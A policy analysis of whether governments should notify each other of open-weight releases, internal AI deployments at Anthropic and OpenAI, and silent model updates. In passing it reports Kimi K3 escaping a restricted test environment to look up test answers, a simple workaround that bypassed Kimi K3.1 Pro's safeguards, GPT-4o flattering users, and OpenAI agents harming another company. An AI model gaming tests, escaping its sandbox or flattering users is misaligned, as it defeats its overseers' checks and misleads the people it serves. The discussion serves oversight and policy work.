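An open model's safeguards may be weak even before anyone retrains it. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of the research group FAR.AI found that the model helped with only 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but that a simple workaround raised this to as much as 99.4 percent. They published the result on 9 November, several days after the weights were released. Moonshot can strengthen its hosted service and its next model, but it can't fix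 the copies people already have. Kimi K3's weights were also already public when it drew scrutiny in August for escaping a restricted test environment to look up a test's answers online.

### When a notice would have to arrive

A late notice about a hosted model still has some use. If a foreign government learned on launch day that a model could disable its power grid, it could ask the developer's home government to have the model withdrawn or its safeguards tightened. If the weights had been published, that request would come too late. The foreign government could download the model and learn more by testing it than from a diplomatic message, so a notice after publication would add something only if it contained test results that the developer had not made public.

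The lead time therefore has to end when outsiders can first download the weights. If a rule counted back from the first hosted launch instead, the key date for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 23 October, when Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. A 30-day notice of the weight release would have been due on 5 October for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 18 days before Moonshot told the public about the model, and on 1 November for Ergo.

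The notice could have achieved more for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Network operators could have brought forward urgent repairs if they had learned on 5 October that a free model would soon be more than twice as good as its predecessor at exploiting software flaws. The notice might also have prompted outside testers to ask for early access, and before publishing the model, Moonshot could have fixed any weaknesses they found. But a notice alone doesn't give testers access, so this second benefit would have depended on Moonshot's cooperation.

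The case for notifying other governments about Ergo is weaker. When Amazon released Ergo, a more capable model was already free to download, so attackers probably gained little. Other governments would mainly have learned from a notice that they had no reason to hurry.

A notice for an open-weight release would need three fields that the minimal launch notice lacks: the date downloads begin, the minimum hardware needed to run the model, and a description of what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards. The last is the most important, since Ergo's users needed only a day to remove its safeguards.

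### Does a closed model's launch already give warning?

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights, usually reach a given level of ability before open ones. Amazon's in-house software test, whose results it published with Ergo, gives a rough idea of the gap. Ergo scored 65.4 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6. Both beat the previous generation of closed models, which scored at most 55.3 percent, but current closed models scored between 78.7 and 85.3. Constantin reported that Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro also remains behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. Neither comparison shows how many months open models are behind.

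Governments can still use a closed launch to forecast roughly when open models will have the same capabilities. Suppose an American company launches a closed model on 1 March that is the first that can break into a certain kind of hospital network. If open models are six months behind, anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same in about September. A health ministry could plan repairs on that basis without anyone notifying it.

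The forecast is unreliable in several ways. First, a single figure for the gap hides large differences between tasks. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 percent on DeepSWE, a public programming test, ahead of every closed model listed, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2 percent. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, it scored 13.1 percent against Fable's 72.6 percent. A ministry that assumed the same gap for both kinds of work would have worried too little about programming or too much about very long tasks.

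The gap can also change quickly. Between July and October, Moonshot's score on its exploit test rose by almost 48 percentage points, even though K3.1 Pro is only K3 with more training. The best closed models also improved over those months, so the gap may not have shrunk by much. But a forecast made in July could not have accounted for either change.

The forecast fails more seriously if no publicly known closed model comes first, because its months are counted from the day outsiders learn of one. A company might keep its strongest model for internal work, and outsiders would not know to start counting. Or a developer might reach a new level of ability and publish the weights at once. Nothing technical prevents this, and a company that wanted to weaken its competitors might have a commercial reason to do it.

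Even a correct forecast leaves out the developer, the exact date and the safeguards. Someone who downloads a model can run it without filters like the ones that screen requests to Fable, so the hospital network in the example would face an equally capable model with much weaker barriers to misuse. The forecast is good enough for deciding how much to spend on repairs this year, but not for deciding which week to have a hospital's engineers on call. A notice could provide that date.

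### What the rule would have to say

The two releases show how much the phrase "a release of frontier model weights" leaves undefined. The table applies five possible triggers to both releases.

| Trigger | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new base model | No, since it is a further-trained K3 | Probably | Misses large gains from later training |
| Every published version | Yes | Yes, three times | Far too many notices |
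| More than 1 trillion parameters | Yes | Yes, by Amazon's count | Size is a poor guide to ability |
| Better at hacking than any model already free to download | No, by Moonshot's figures | Unknown | Developers can stay just below the best rival |
| Hacking ability above a fixed score | Yes, if the line were 50 percent on Moonshot's test | Unknown | The score needs regular review |

#### First releases and variants

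A rule limited to new base models would have required notice of Kimi K3 in July but not of K3.1 Pro, although the later version was far better at exploiting software. A rule covering every version would require redundant notices. For example, Amazon published Ergo at three levels of numerical precision, with sizes from 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes, according to *Ergo*, an entry in the software directory TrustList. These are the same model in differently compressed files, so other governments don't need a separate notice for each.

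Compression does matter in one respect, because a smaller file runs on cheaper machines and so reaches more people. But anyone can compress a model once its weights are public, so the simplest solution is for the sender to assume that compressed copies will appear and to cover them all in the first notice.

When a developer trains its model further, it should have to send a new notice if the new version is clearly more capable in a dangerous area than the last version its government notified to other states. A rule could use the amount of additional computing as a second test, as the European Union does when deciding whether a changed model counts as new. Versions made by other people should usually fall outside the rule. Nobody can give advance notice of the thousands of small alterations that anonymous users make, and a first notice that describes the model without its safeguards already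 covers the most predictable alteration, which is removing them.

#### Size or ability

Parameter counts are a less objective basis for a notification threshold than they seem. The download page for Amazon's Ergo lists 598 billion parameters, little more than half the number the company announced, probably because the compressed format packs several values together and the site counts them as one. With a threshold of 1 trillion, Ergo could fall above or below it depending on who counted. Size is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as Ergo but scored lower on Amazon's in-house software test.

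Ability is closer to what other governments want to know. A notification rule could compare a new model's ability with that of models already available or with a fixed score. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the exploit tasks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. A comparison with existing models would therefore have exempted Kimi, but not the version without the cuts, which solved 90.5 percent. Such a rule would reward developers for making cuts like Moonshot's. It would also let a series of strong models appear without notice as long as each stayed slightly behind the best one available, and a foreign government might still misread the first model it heard about.

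A fixed score would cover all of these. It also suits a first agreement better, because a developer can apply it without knowing what its competitors are about to release. The test would have to measure the model with its safeguards removed, and someone other than the developer should be able to repeat it. States would need to raise the score as ordinary models improved.

#### Small developers and leaks

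An ability threshold applies to start-ups as much as to Amazon. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) lists the start-ups Arcee AI and Reflection among American developers of open-weight models, alongside Nvidia and Meta. A small company can fill in a one-page notice, but it may not be able to afford hacking tests. A government could exempt any model that is both small and built without specialised hacking data, and offer free testing for the rest.

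That would still miss a few people who retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro for hacking and publish the result under a false name. Their government would learn of it when everyone else did. A government cannot give advance notice of a release it does not expect, and a rule requiring it to do so would eventually put every state in breach.

Leaks pose the same problem in a worse form, because if thieves published the weights of a leading closed model, attackers would have it immediately instead of waiting for open models to catch up. The developer would probably find out first, and its government could tell others within a day which model it was and what it could do. A leak is an incident rather than a deployment, so the planned US–China incident channel would be the natural place to report it. A rule on open-weight releases should cover only intentional publication by the developer and specify that leaks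 go through the incident channel. Otherwise, each government could assume that the other procedure applied.

### The dispute over open models

There is a strong case for making weight releases the first deployments that governments notify, because they cannot be reversed. If a government misjudges a hosted model, the developer can still change it, but a mistake about published weights is permanent. A notification rule is also practical for open-weight releases, because the download begins at a definite time and a missing notice would be obvious.

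MacCarthy and Schonander make the main political argument against it in their Brookings commentary. They write that almost all Chinese models are open, because Chinese companies want to embed them in technology at home and abroad. Beijing would therefore see pressure on open models in AI risk talks as an indirect attempt to hold back those companies. They also argue that such pressure would contradict American policy. A US government report of July 2024 recommended no restrictions on open models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 credits them with "geostrategic value".

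They argue against pressure to restrict or abandon open models, and do not discuss advance notice. They would welcome joint technical work on making open models safer, which they call an unsolved problem. But Chinese officials have reasons to suspect that a request for advance notice would lead to a request to restrict open models. The White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and The Rundown AI mentions reports of possible new American restrictions on Chinese AI companies. According to Scientific American, Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". An official in Beijing could easily see safety concerns about open models as a way to protect American companies that sell closed ones.

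Developers also worry about delay. A government that learns of a release 30 days ahead could use that time to ask for a postponement, and American officials have already persuaded OpenAI to limit a closed model. Delay can be expensive for open developers too. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights let other companies serve customers Moonshot had to turn away.

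#### Would notice without a veto be enough?

A notice that gives the recipient no right to object answers part of this. Washington could not use it to stop or delay a Chinese release or to demand changes, so China would give up some secrecy but no control over its models. The loss of secrecy would probably be small. Moonshot told the public about both K3 and K3.1 Pro well over a week before it planned to release the weights, so Beijing could have met a ten-day rule by forwarding the company's blog post.

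Amazon would have had to change more. It announced Ergo and released its weights on the same day, so a notice on 1 November would have told Chinese officials about the product before American customers knew of it. Ergo was aimed at customers of Chinese models. Matt Wood, the AI and technology chief of Amazon's cloud business, told Fried that the company saw a gap for a capable open model from a trusted American organisation. Amazon might reasonably have objected that the notice would warn the competitors it hoped to replace.

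Even if other states cannot veto a release, the developer's own government would receive the information first and could press the company to delay, whatever the agreement with other states said. Governments could reduce this risk by promising not to use the notice as grounds for a review, although a company would have to trust them to keep that promise in an emergency. People who most fear open models would have the opposite complaint, that a dangerous release could still go ahead on schedule. At best, the notice could give defenders a few extra weeks.

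Reciprocity would reassure Beijing more than the lack of a veto would. A rule limited to open weights would apply mostly to Chinese companies, even though Amazon, Nvidia and Meta now publish such models, and it would not cover the strongest American models. If the agreement also covered public launches of closed models, each country would have to report the kind of release in which its own companies lead. The two governments could also accept a dated public announcement in place of a confidential notice. A developer would then inform its customers and the rival state at the same time, and neither government would have to give the other commercial secrets.

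## Internal deployment at Anthropic and OpenAI: models at work before anyone outside knows

Anyone could see that Moonshot AI and Amazon had published their weights, but other governments may not know that a model exists when only the company's own staff use it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Companies also use unreleased models to develop the next ones, so a government that misses an internal deployment may not notice that a foreign company's research has sped up.

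### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them forecasts of a future model's results, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

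On 5 November, METR published its conclusions, estimating that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmark results into one score. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

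The figure depends a good deal on the method. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was more confident that training compute was not the cause, since compute had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration.

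Outsiders could hardly have discovered this by testing the models on sale. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help competing developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research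 right now*, readers therefore know that METR had reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, but they cannot examine them. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects that its models' abilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is plausibly the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other resources.

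In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in a confidential version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

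In early November Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 9 November, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both documents can be right, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

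A notification rule that borrowed this threshold would have to specify whether it applied to individual models or to a company's research as a whole. The US government would have had nothing to report on 10 November under the first version, but would have owed other states a notice that day under the second. The developer would decide when the duty began in either case, and the August report shows that it would have a lot of discretion. The report's estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of two, but the difference would hardly matter to another government.

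### A mathematical result from an internal model

An unreleased model can also have abilities that outsiders do not suspect. In October 2026 an internal Claude model overturned a central assumption of computer science about 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a long list of simple conditions can all be true at once. With *n* yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and computer scientists had widely assumed that even the best method's running time would grow exponentially with *n*. The model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October without human input, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The company published the result later that month. OpenAI released its own AI-written refutation on 26 October, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

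The gap between discovery and publication was at most about two weeks. During that time, Anthropic had evidence that its model could disprove an assumption on which many other results in the field depended, while foreign governments could judge the company only by the models it sold. The gap would have been longer if Anthropic had chosen to keep the result secret. Other governments could have learned from a deployment notice that staff were using a model much better at mathematics than any on sale, and those whose codes rely on hard mathematical problems would have had reason to ask more. The notice would not have revealed the algorithm, since it would have arrived before the model found it.

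Internal use can also cause direct harm outside the company, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents harmed another company. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons committee chair asks British ministers what reporting requirements exist for such incidents.

### What the law counts

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are unusual because they expressly cover internal use. Both require large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from that use. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a word neither law defines. Suppose 40 researchers at one company let a model run experiments day and night, while 4,000 employees at another use a model to tidy up their emails. The first company could argue that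 its use was not extensive because few people are involved, and the second could argue the same because the work is trivial.

The quarterly summaries contain less than another government would want, because they describe risks without the underlying test data and the states cannot independently verify them. Neither law specifies which changes to an internal system require an update before the next summary. New York, unlike California, makes developers register, so its officials at least know which companies the law covers, but the register does not list the companies' internal systems.

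Kwon and Casper find a wider information problem in all the rules they examine. When a company sells a model, regulators can learn about it from users, journalists, researchers and competitors. They have none of these sources when a company uses a model only internally, so they cannot reliably find out which systems exist, what the systems can do or how staff use them. For example, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials demand a model's code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Its penalties would also apply only once a company released the model externally. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

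#### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies. The strongest argument that it does is the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". Giving a developer's staff in Dublin an unreleased coding system seems to fit that definition.

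Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, sets out three further routes by which the Act might apply. First, a company might place a system on the market by making it available for business purposes, including its own. Second, the Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, which would include a developer's European staff. Third, it applies when people in the EU use a system's output, so it might cover a model that ran only in California if engineers in Dublin worked with the code it wrote.

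One argument against applying the Act to internal use is that the Act uses the phrase "placing on the market" for general-purpose models, and a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on any market. Apollo Research replies that staff normally use such a model as part of a larger system, and that under the Act's recitals this integration counts as placing it on the market. Another argument relies on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes into service. The exemption clearly covers training and early tests, but it seems to end once staff start using the model for real work.

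The exemption for scientific research is harder to assess. It covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research considers it narrow, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. By that distinction, the exemption would cover a model built only to study how neural networks work, but not one that helps design a commercial chatbot. The narrow reading is plausible, but Apollo Research concedes that the European Commission could interpret scientific research more broadly and include very large projects.

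Even a ruling in favour of coverage might not give the Commission timely information. Kwon and Casper note that developers owe a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market, whereas the main document about internal systems is a high-level safety framework. The Code of Practice asks developers to describe in the Model Report how they have used the model to develop other models, and to outline how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of AI. A government could learn a good deal from these answers, but probably after the internal use had begun.

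### Choosing a trigger for "large"

An international rule would need a more precise term than "extensively", because nearly every company that builds a model tries it out internally. The rule has to separate ordinary use from a deployment that could change the pace of research. The table compares five possible triggers.

| Trigger | Who can measure it | How a developer could avoid it | What a notice would reveal |
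|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by internal models | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | Count the work as training, or spread it over several companies' machines | How much the company invests in AI-run research |
| Number of agents | The developer | Run fewer agents for longer, or count a team as one | The scale of use, but little about its value |
| Permissions granted | The developer, or an auditor who can inspect access settings | Keep a human approval step that means little | How far the company trusts the model |
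| Share of research work done by AI | The developer, through logs and staff surveys | Choose a favourable definition of research work | How close the company is to automating research |
| Measured acceleration | The developer, or an outside assessor with internal data | Choose favourable benchmarks or a different starting period | How much faster the company is improving its models |

#### Computing power and agents

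The same model can achieve much more when a company runs it with a large amount of computing power. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference between a developer's use and an ordinary customer's at something like 10,000 times. That figure is loose, but with a gap that large, another government could underestimate an internal deployment even if it could buy the same model.

A threshold based on the share of computing power a company uses internally could miss growth in that use if the company's total computing power grew faster. Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips and uses 50,000 of them, or 10 percent, to run internal research agents. A year later it has a million chips and uses 90,000 for those agents. That use has grown by 80 percent, but its share has fallen to 9 percent. A threshold set at a fixed amount of computing power would avoid this problem, though states would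 have to raise it as chips improved. They would also have to decide how to count reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task, because a company could otherwise label much of its agents' work as training.

Counting agents looks easier but is less informative, because one agent may spend a week on a difficult experiment while a hundred others each correct a spelling mistake. Kwon and Casper describe arrangements in which one AI system decides which others to call on, so that even the company might struggle to say where one system ends and the next begins. A count might still be useful as supporting information if the notice also gave the agents' total running time.

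#### Permissions

Permissions are the best candidate for an event notice because a company grants them at a definite time and records the change in its access settings. Kwon and Casper list several that outside customers never receive, including access to the company's private code, the right to change experimental code and the ability to start training runs. A rule could require notice when a developer first allows a model to start large training runs without a person approving each one. Another government would learn from the notice that the company had handed an important decision to a model, but would learn nothing about how the company trains its models.

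A company could keep a human approval step that provides little oversight. If an engineer has to approve 500 requests in an eight-hour day, each gets less than a minute, and the model is in practice making the decisions. An auditor could detect this by checking how often people refuse requests and how long they spend on each one. The rule would also need a minimum amount of computing power, or governments could have to notify other states about a short experiment by a single researcher.

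#### Research work and measured acceleration

The share of research that AI performs is closer to what other governments want to know, but companies have no agreed way to calculate it. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results, so that figure is not AI's share of the research. If this other work takes up half of their time and AI does not shorten it, even instant coding can only double what they produce. Thomas Kwa, who has modelled what Anthropic's code output implies about its researchers' speed, notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

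Staff surveys are not much better. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. A notification threshold based on such answers could change whenever a company rewrote its questionnaire.

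Measured acceleration is the measure closest to the reason for worrying about internal deployment, but it also takes the longest to establish. METR needed eleven weeks inside the company, and its alternative analyses still ranged from almost no change to nearly a tripling. By the time an assessor had a reliable figure, the deployment that caused the acceleration might be many months old.

States would also have to agree on whether to measure overall progress or researchers' speed. Cotra estimates that if Anthropic's overall progress has doubled, AI must have made its researchers perhaps ten times as fast. Progress depends on better methods and more computing power. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four without faster growth in computing power would require three units from better methods. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour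 and computers for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so tripling the output with the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the figure higher.

The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar gain of about twelve times. A rule that required notice of a "fivefold acceleration" would therefore apply to Anthropic if it referred to researchers' labour, but not if it referred to the models' progress. Acceleration is better suited to a regular report, in which a company can explain its method and correct earlier figures, than to an alert with a deadline.

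### Would a notice help rivals?

The main objection to notifying other states of internal deployments is that it could give competitors valuable information. An internal deployment may be the source of a company's advantage, whereas a launch notice describes a product that everyone will soon see. If a rival learned that a certain use of AI had doubled the speed of research, it would know that the approach worked and could assign more people and computers to copying it.

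Anthropic has already refused to give such information to a friendly country's parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked the company for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December, writing in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

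Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He also said that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure is useful for notifying allies, but it would not help much with China, since the US government could not expect Beijing to keep American research secrets from Chinese companies.

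A notice might also make governments and companies race harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI can take over the work of improving AI. A competitor with the same belief would treat news of Anthropic's progress as a reason to hurry. Public appeals for restraint have not removed this pressure. Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down when METR published its findings (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Governments could react the same way. Chinese officials who learned that an American company had doubled its pace might relax safety rules at home or try to steal the model's weights.

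Secrecy also has risks, because a government with no information may overestimate how far ahead its rival is. It is hard to say which danger is greater, but the events of November offer some evidence about the risks of limited disclosure. Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, and it let METR publish the estimate that progress had roughly doubled. Chinese officials could read both. Anthropic may have had little choice about the prospectus, since firms that sell shares must disclose important facts, but it could have redacted METR's figure and chose not to. It evidently considered the explanation for its progress much more sensitive than the amount.

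### Ways to reveal less

One solution is for a government to report in coarse bands whether the fastest developer under its authority had accelerated by less than 1.5 times, by 1.5 to 3 times, or by more than 3 times. METR's main estimate for Anthropic, with its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, would fit in the middle band. Some of its alternative analyses would fall in the lowest, so the notice should also include how certain the developer is. The choice of boundaries also matters. With a single threshold at two, Anthropic could say in August that it had not reached the threshold, even though its private estimate was almost two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

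Reporting in bands would work for computing power too. If a company said it used between 50,000 and 200,000 chips for internal research agents, competitors would get only a vague idea of its plans, but another government would know that this was more than a small experiment.

Governments could also delay the notice. If the US government had notified others 90 days after OpenAI's staff received GPT-4, they would still have learned of the model about three months before its launch, and OpenAI would have had those 90 days to benefit from its lead in private. A fixed delay would leave other governments further behind as research speeds up. At the pace METR found, 90 days of work at Anthropic brings about as much progress as 180 days did before. States would need to shorten the delay if this acceleration continued. Delay is also a poor choice for the permissions trigger, because other states would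 want to know about a loss of human control over training while someone could still reverse it.

A third option is a periodic declaration. Each government would report on the same dates every year, whether or not anything had changed. No one could infer from the date of a report when a company had started using a new model, and officials would not have to decide whether a gradual change counted as an event. A quarterly schedule would match the summaries that developers already prepare for California and will soon prepare for New York. Without having to name the companies, a declaration could give the number with large internal deployments, the band for computing power, the most far-reaching permission any model has, and whether an outside assessor has checked the answers.

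A government with nothing to report would have to say so, which would make a deployment harder to conceal because officials would have to send a false statement rather than stay silent. But states have often neglected similar paperwork, including under the Biological Weapons Convention. A quarterly declaration can also be three months out of date when it arrives, so it would make sense to add an immediate notice for the one step that has a clear date, which is letting a model start large training runs without human approval.

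The US government cannot currently send either document because no federal rule requires companies to give it the information. To get it, the government would have to extend June's voluntary framework to internal use or obtain California's summaries, which lack some of the necessary details.

Checking the declarations would be harder still. An outside assessor with METR's level of access could confirm that a company had chosen the right band without publishing the evidence, and Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer will sometimes accept such an arrangement. But Beijing would have to trust an American nonprofit that works under an American company's redaction rules, and Washington would have to trust an assessor working under Chinese law. Until they do, a government that receives a declaration about internal deployment would have little beyond the sender's reputation on which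 to judge it.

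## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: how a small change altered a system used by hundreds of millions

In late April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT without announcing it, and the chatbot began to flatter its users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the effect was publicly visible, unlike the effects of an internal deployment. But OpenAI had told outsiders very little about the change and had not foreseen this effect.

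### From the rollout to the rollback

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained the training.

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI had the model write answers to many prompts, scored them with a set of reward signals, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked useful on its own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new version also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

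The updated model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. The company launched the update because the users had reacted well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 30 April, Willison (2025) called the episode a big story and had already heard from several journalists wanting to write about it.

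OpenAI said it had not announced the update because it expected it to be fairly subtle. It promised to announce future changes to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to list their known limitations. Later in the same post, it says only that it will try to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. This weaker promise depends on OpenAI recognising that a change is meaningful, which it failed to do in April.

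A diplomatic notice sent before the rollout would have wrongly described the update as a modest improvement in personality and memory, because that is what OpenAI believed it was releasing. A notice sent after the rollback would have repeated what OpenAI had already published on its blog.

### Grok: new instructions for the same model

A company can also change a chatbot without retraining it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, someone altered its system prompt, and it began posting about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's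 review process. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders could therefore read the next controversial change. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and antisemitic posts followed, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts. But xAI's own explanation, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), was an update to other software that feeds into the chatbot. The company said this update was independent of the underlying language model and was active for 16 hours. A published prompt may therefore reveal only part of what has changed.

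### Six kinds of change

New weights and new instructions are two of the ways in which a system can change after its release. The table lists four more.

| Change | Example | What outsiders can detect |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The GPT-4o update | Often that something changed, by repeating the same inputs |
| New instructions | Grok in May 2025 | Different answers, or the text itself if the developer publishes it |
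| New tools | A chatbot gains the ability to run code | The tool, if all users get it; little, if only selected customers do |
| More computing per answer | A model reasons for ten minutes instead of one | Slower or costlier answers, though busy servers can have the same effect |
| Looser safeguards | A filter stops blocking requests for attack code | Fewer refusals, if testers try the right requests |
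| Wider access | A restricted model goes to 100 more companies | Nothing from the model's answers; only announcements or leaks |

Users' impressions are weak evidence of any of these changes. In April 2026 some of Anthropic's heaviest users complained that Claude was thinking less before answering. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that people notice more flaws as they get used to a model that once seemed magical.

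#### A hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The closest security-related case from 2026 is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June with a measure that made answers worse on some topics in AI development, such as AI chip design, without notifying users when this was happening. This was not strictly a silent update, because the measure was present at launch and Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the secrecy had angered AI researchers, and Anthropic withdrew the policy.

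If Anthropic had added the same measure later and not disclosed it, a foreign chip designer could have received deliberately poor answers without knowing. Outside monitoring would probably have missed it. If the measure affects 0.03 percent of requests, a sample of 1,000 ordinary requests has only about a 26 percent chance of including an affected one, and one poor answer would hardly stand out.

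### The 2023 study of GPT-4

Researchers were measuring such changes two years before the GPT-4o update. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered these as separate, dated versions, so users could tell there had been an update, but they did not know what it had changed. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

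| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
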